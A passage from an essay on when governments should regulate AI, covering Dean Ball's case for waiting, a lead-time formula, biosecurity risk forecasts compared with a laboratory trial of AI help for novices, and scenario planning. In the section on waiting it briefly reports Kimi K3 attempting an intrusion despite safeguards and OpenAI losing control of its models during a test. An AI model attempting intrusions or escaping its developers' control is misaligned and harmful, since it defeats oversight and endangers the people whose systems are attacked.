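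Sarma and colleagues warn that premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, weaken defensive tools and discourage research. Some of this harm is hard to see, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic limits would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

A company can also slow down on its own. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In October, after reading Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. If the cyber time horizon of Anthropic's models would otherwise double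 every 4.7 months, a six-week delay makes that horizon about 18% shorter on any given date than it would have been. The delay might give the company useful time to improve its safeguards, but it does not slow other developers.

### Whether to wait for evidence

Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball, argues for waiting. Ball was criticising SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI that the governor later vetoed. He thought legislators were "stabbing in the dark", and that if they waited for clearer evidence of danger they could write a law that addressed the likeliest risks. He argued that waiting would be a mistake only if all of these were true:

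- Models go suddenly from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
- Nobody controls them properly, for example because a developer releases the weights or an attacker builds a model.
- Governments remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the first condition the most believable. AISI's test results on the harder simulated network went from no successes to success in every completed run. This supports his view, although success on a simulated network is not itself a catastrophe.

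The second condition looks more plausible than it did in 2024. Ball doubted that open-weight developers would release a dangerous model and expected companies with closed models to monitor them well. Since then, Kimi K3's safeguards have failed to stop it from attempting an intrusion, and OpenAI has lost control of its models during a test.

So far, Ball has been right that governments would not stay indifferent. California passed SB 53 a year after the veto, and the delay gave the state time to consult experts. But a government can react quickly and still be too late if the safeguard takes years to build.

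Bengio and colleagues' evidence dilemma is the main objection to waiting, but it covers the dangers of acting too early as well. Lead time can help an official decide which danger is greater. Suppose she waits until tests first show a dangerous ability. Let *D* be the time the government then needs to decide what to do, *S* the time it takes to put the safeguard in place, and *B* the time between the first test result and serious harm. Waiting is safe if

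*D* + *S* < *B*

If *D* is 6 to 18 months, as in Ball's third condition, and *S* is three years for hospital networks, *B* must exceed 3.5 to 4.5 years. For a safeguard that takes a month, such as restricting access to a model, *B* must exceed only 7 to 19 months. The few months between Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 suggest that *B* could be too short for either safeguard. But criminals also need time to turn an ability into a large attack, so *B* could be considerably longer than the time the ability takes to spread.

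It therefore makes sense to start slow safeguards before the evidence is clear, and to wait longer before starting quick ones. A government can also shorten *D* by preparing legal powers in advance and deciding later whether to use them.

AI companies faced the same dilemma over biological weapons in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, several released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Later evidence gives some idea of whether the companies were right.

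### A conditional forecast of epidemics

For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI gained certain abilities and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

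| Condition | Experts' median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median participant in its survey expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the forecast was wrong by about five years.

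The experts had said what the risk would be if AI passed the test, whenever that happened, so a wrong date doesn't make their conditional forecast wrong. However, later evidence suggests that the risk didn't jump from 0.3% to 1.5% in April 2025.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helped people in a real laboratory. They gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to complete tasks similar to those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their biological safety filters turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

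The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. The data are consistent with AI multiplying the success rate by anything from 0.24 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks put the improvement at about 1.4 times, though there may have been no improvement. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI helped novices substantially with biology tasks on a computer. Part of the difficulty seems to be laboratory work, for which participants in the Hong trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

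Forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed. Superforecasters said 16% and virologists 40%. Forecasters in the first study had underestimated how soon AI would pass a test, but here they overestimated how much it would help in practice.

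The same 77 people gave a median risk of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028, although AI had already passed the virology test. The first study's conditional forecast implied a figure closer to 1.5%. The groups and questions differed a little, so the comparison isn't strict. But the experts in the first study may have imagined that an AI able to pass the test would also be much more useful in a laboratory. After learning the trial's results, the second group lowered its median to 0.2%.

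In the influenza scenario, the safeguards cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, about nine-tenths of what AI had added. The table's figures are based on three assumptions: the safeguards always remove nine-tenths of AI's contribution, the risk without AI is 0.3%, and an epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people. The risk in the middle row is what Parry and colleagues' forecasters estimated it would be if a future trial found a fivefold improvement.

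| AI's effect on novices | Risk without safeguards | Expected deaths averted per year |
|---|---|---|
| No practical help | 0.3% | 0 |
| 25% succeed in the laboratory, compared with 5% without AI | 0.7% | 360 |
| Half of non-experts can make influenza virus | 1.25% | 850 |

If the government values each life at $1 million, the safeguards are worth $850 million a year in the last case. At a cost of $100 million a year, they would be worth buying if that case had a probability above about 12%, even if AI otherwise added no risk. An epidemic could also kill far more than 100,000 people, which would lower the threshold.

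The advice to adopt safeguards therefore still holds despite the missed date, but more clearly for some measures than for others. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop a skilled attacker who doesn't use AI, so it has some value in every row. Restrictions on AI models are much less useful if the models don't help attackers. The study also included a question about requiring closed weights for the most advanced models, and a government would need better evidence before imposing such a burdensome rule.

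Anyone who relied on the expected date and planned to have safeguards ready by 2030 would have started too late for the test, though perhaps not for the danger itself. A better trigger would be the result of repeating the laboratory trial with new models. The forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so a result of 25% would be a strong reason to tighten the rules. Because a trial takes months and models improve quickly, a government would have to repeat it often.

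### Planning for several futures

If officials can't trust a single forecast, they can look for policies that work in several possible futures. Xavier argues that rules for AI should remain usable whether progress slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates. The OECD has written scenarios for all three because current evidence can't rule any of them out, but it doesn't give probabilities. Xavier recommends that public bodies prepare stricter controls to use if certain abilities emerge or certain incidents occur, and review their rules every three or six months. He has not tested this framework in practice.

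Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much they depend on when very capable AI arrives. Some are useful in any scenario, such as hiring technical experts, testing models and building international forums. Others make sense only on a particular timeline, and officials should state which timeline they are assuming and revisit it. For security, Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for the earlier plausible dates and responding to what models can do, without waiting for widespread use. Help for displaced workers can depend more on observed job losses, but programmes such as retraining and better unemployment insurance take years to build, so governments should start before the losses appear.

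Scenario planning helps officials find gaps in their plans. An official who had considered only steady AI progress might discover that her three-year hospital project would be far too slow if progress accelerated, and add a temporary safeguard.

A list of possible futures without probabilities can justify doing very little or almost anything. Consider the $1 billion safeguard against a $50 billion cyberattack that would happen only if progress accelerated. An official who insists that a policy pay off in every scenario will reject the safeguard, because the money is wasted if progress slows, and may end up funding only reports and monitoring. A colleague who plans for the worst scenario will buy the safeguard and many others, because each costs little compared with a catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues warn that such reasoning can justify almost any level of spending on precaution.

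Officials may also compromise by doing a little of everything. If ten safeguards each need $500 million to work, dividing $1 billion equally among them gives each $100 million, so none would work. The same money could fully fund two, but to choose them an official has to decide which dangers are more likely and which safeguards would do more good. For the cyberattack, under the cost-loss rule, she only has to judge whether the chance of acceleration is above or below 2%, but she can't judge that from the scenarios alone.
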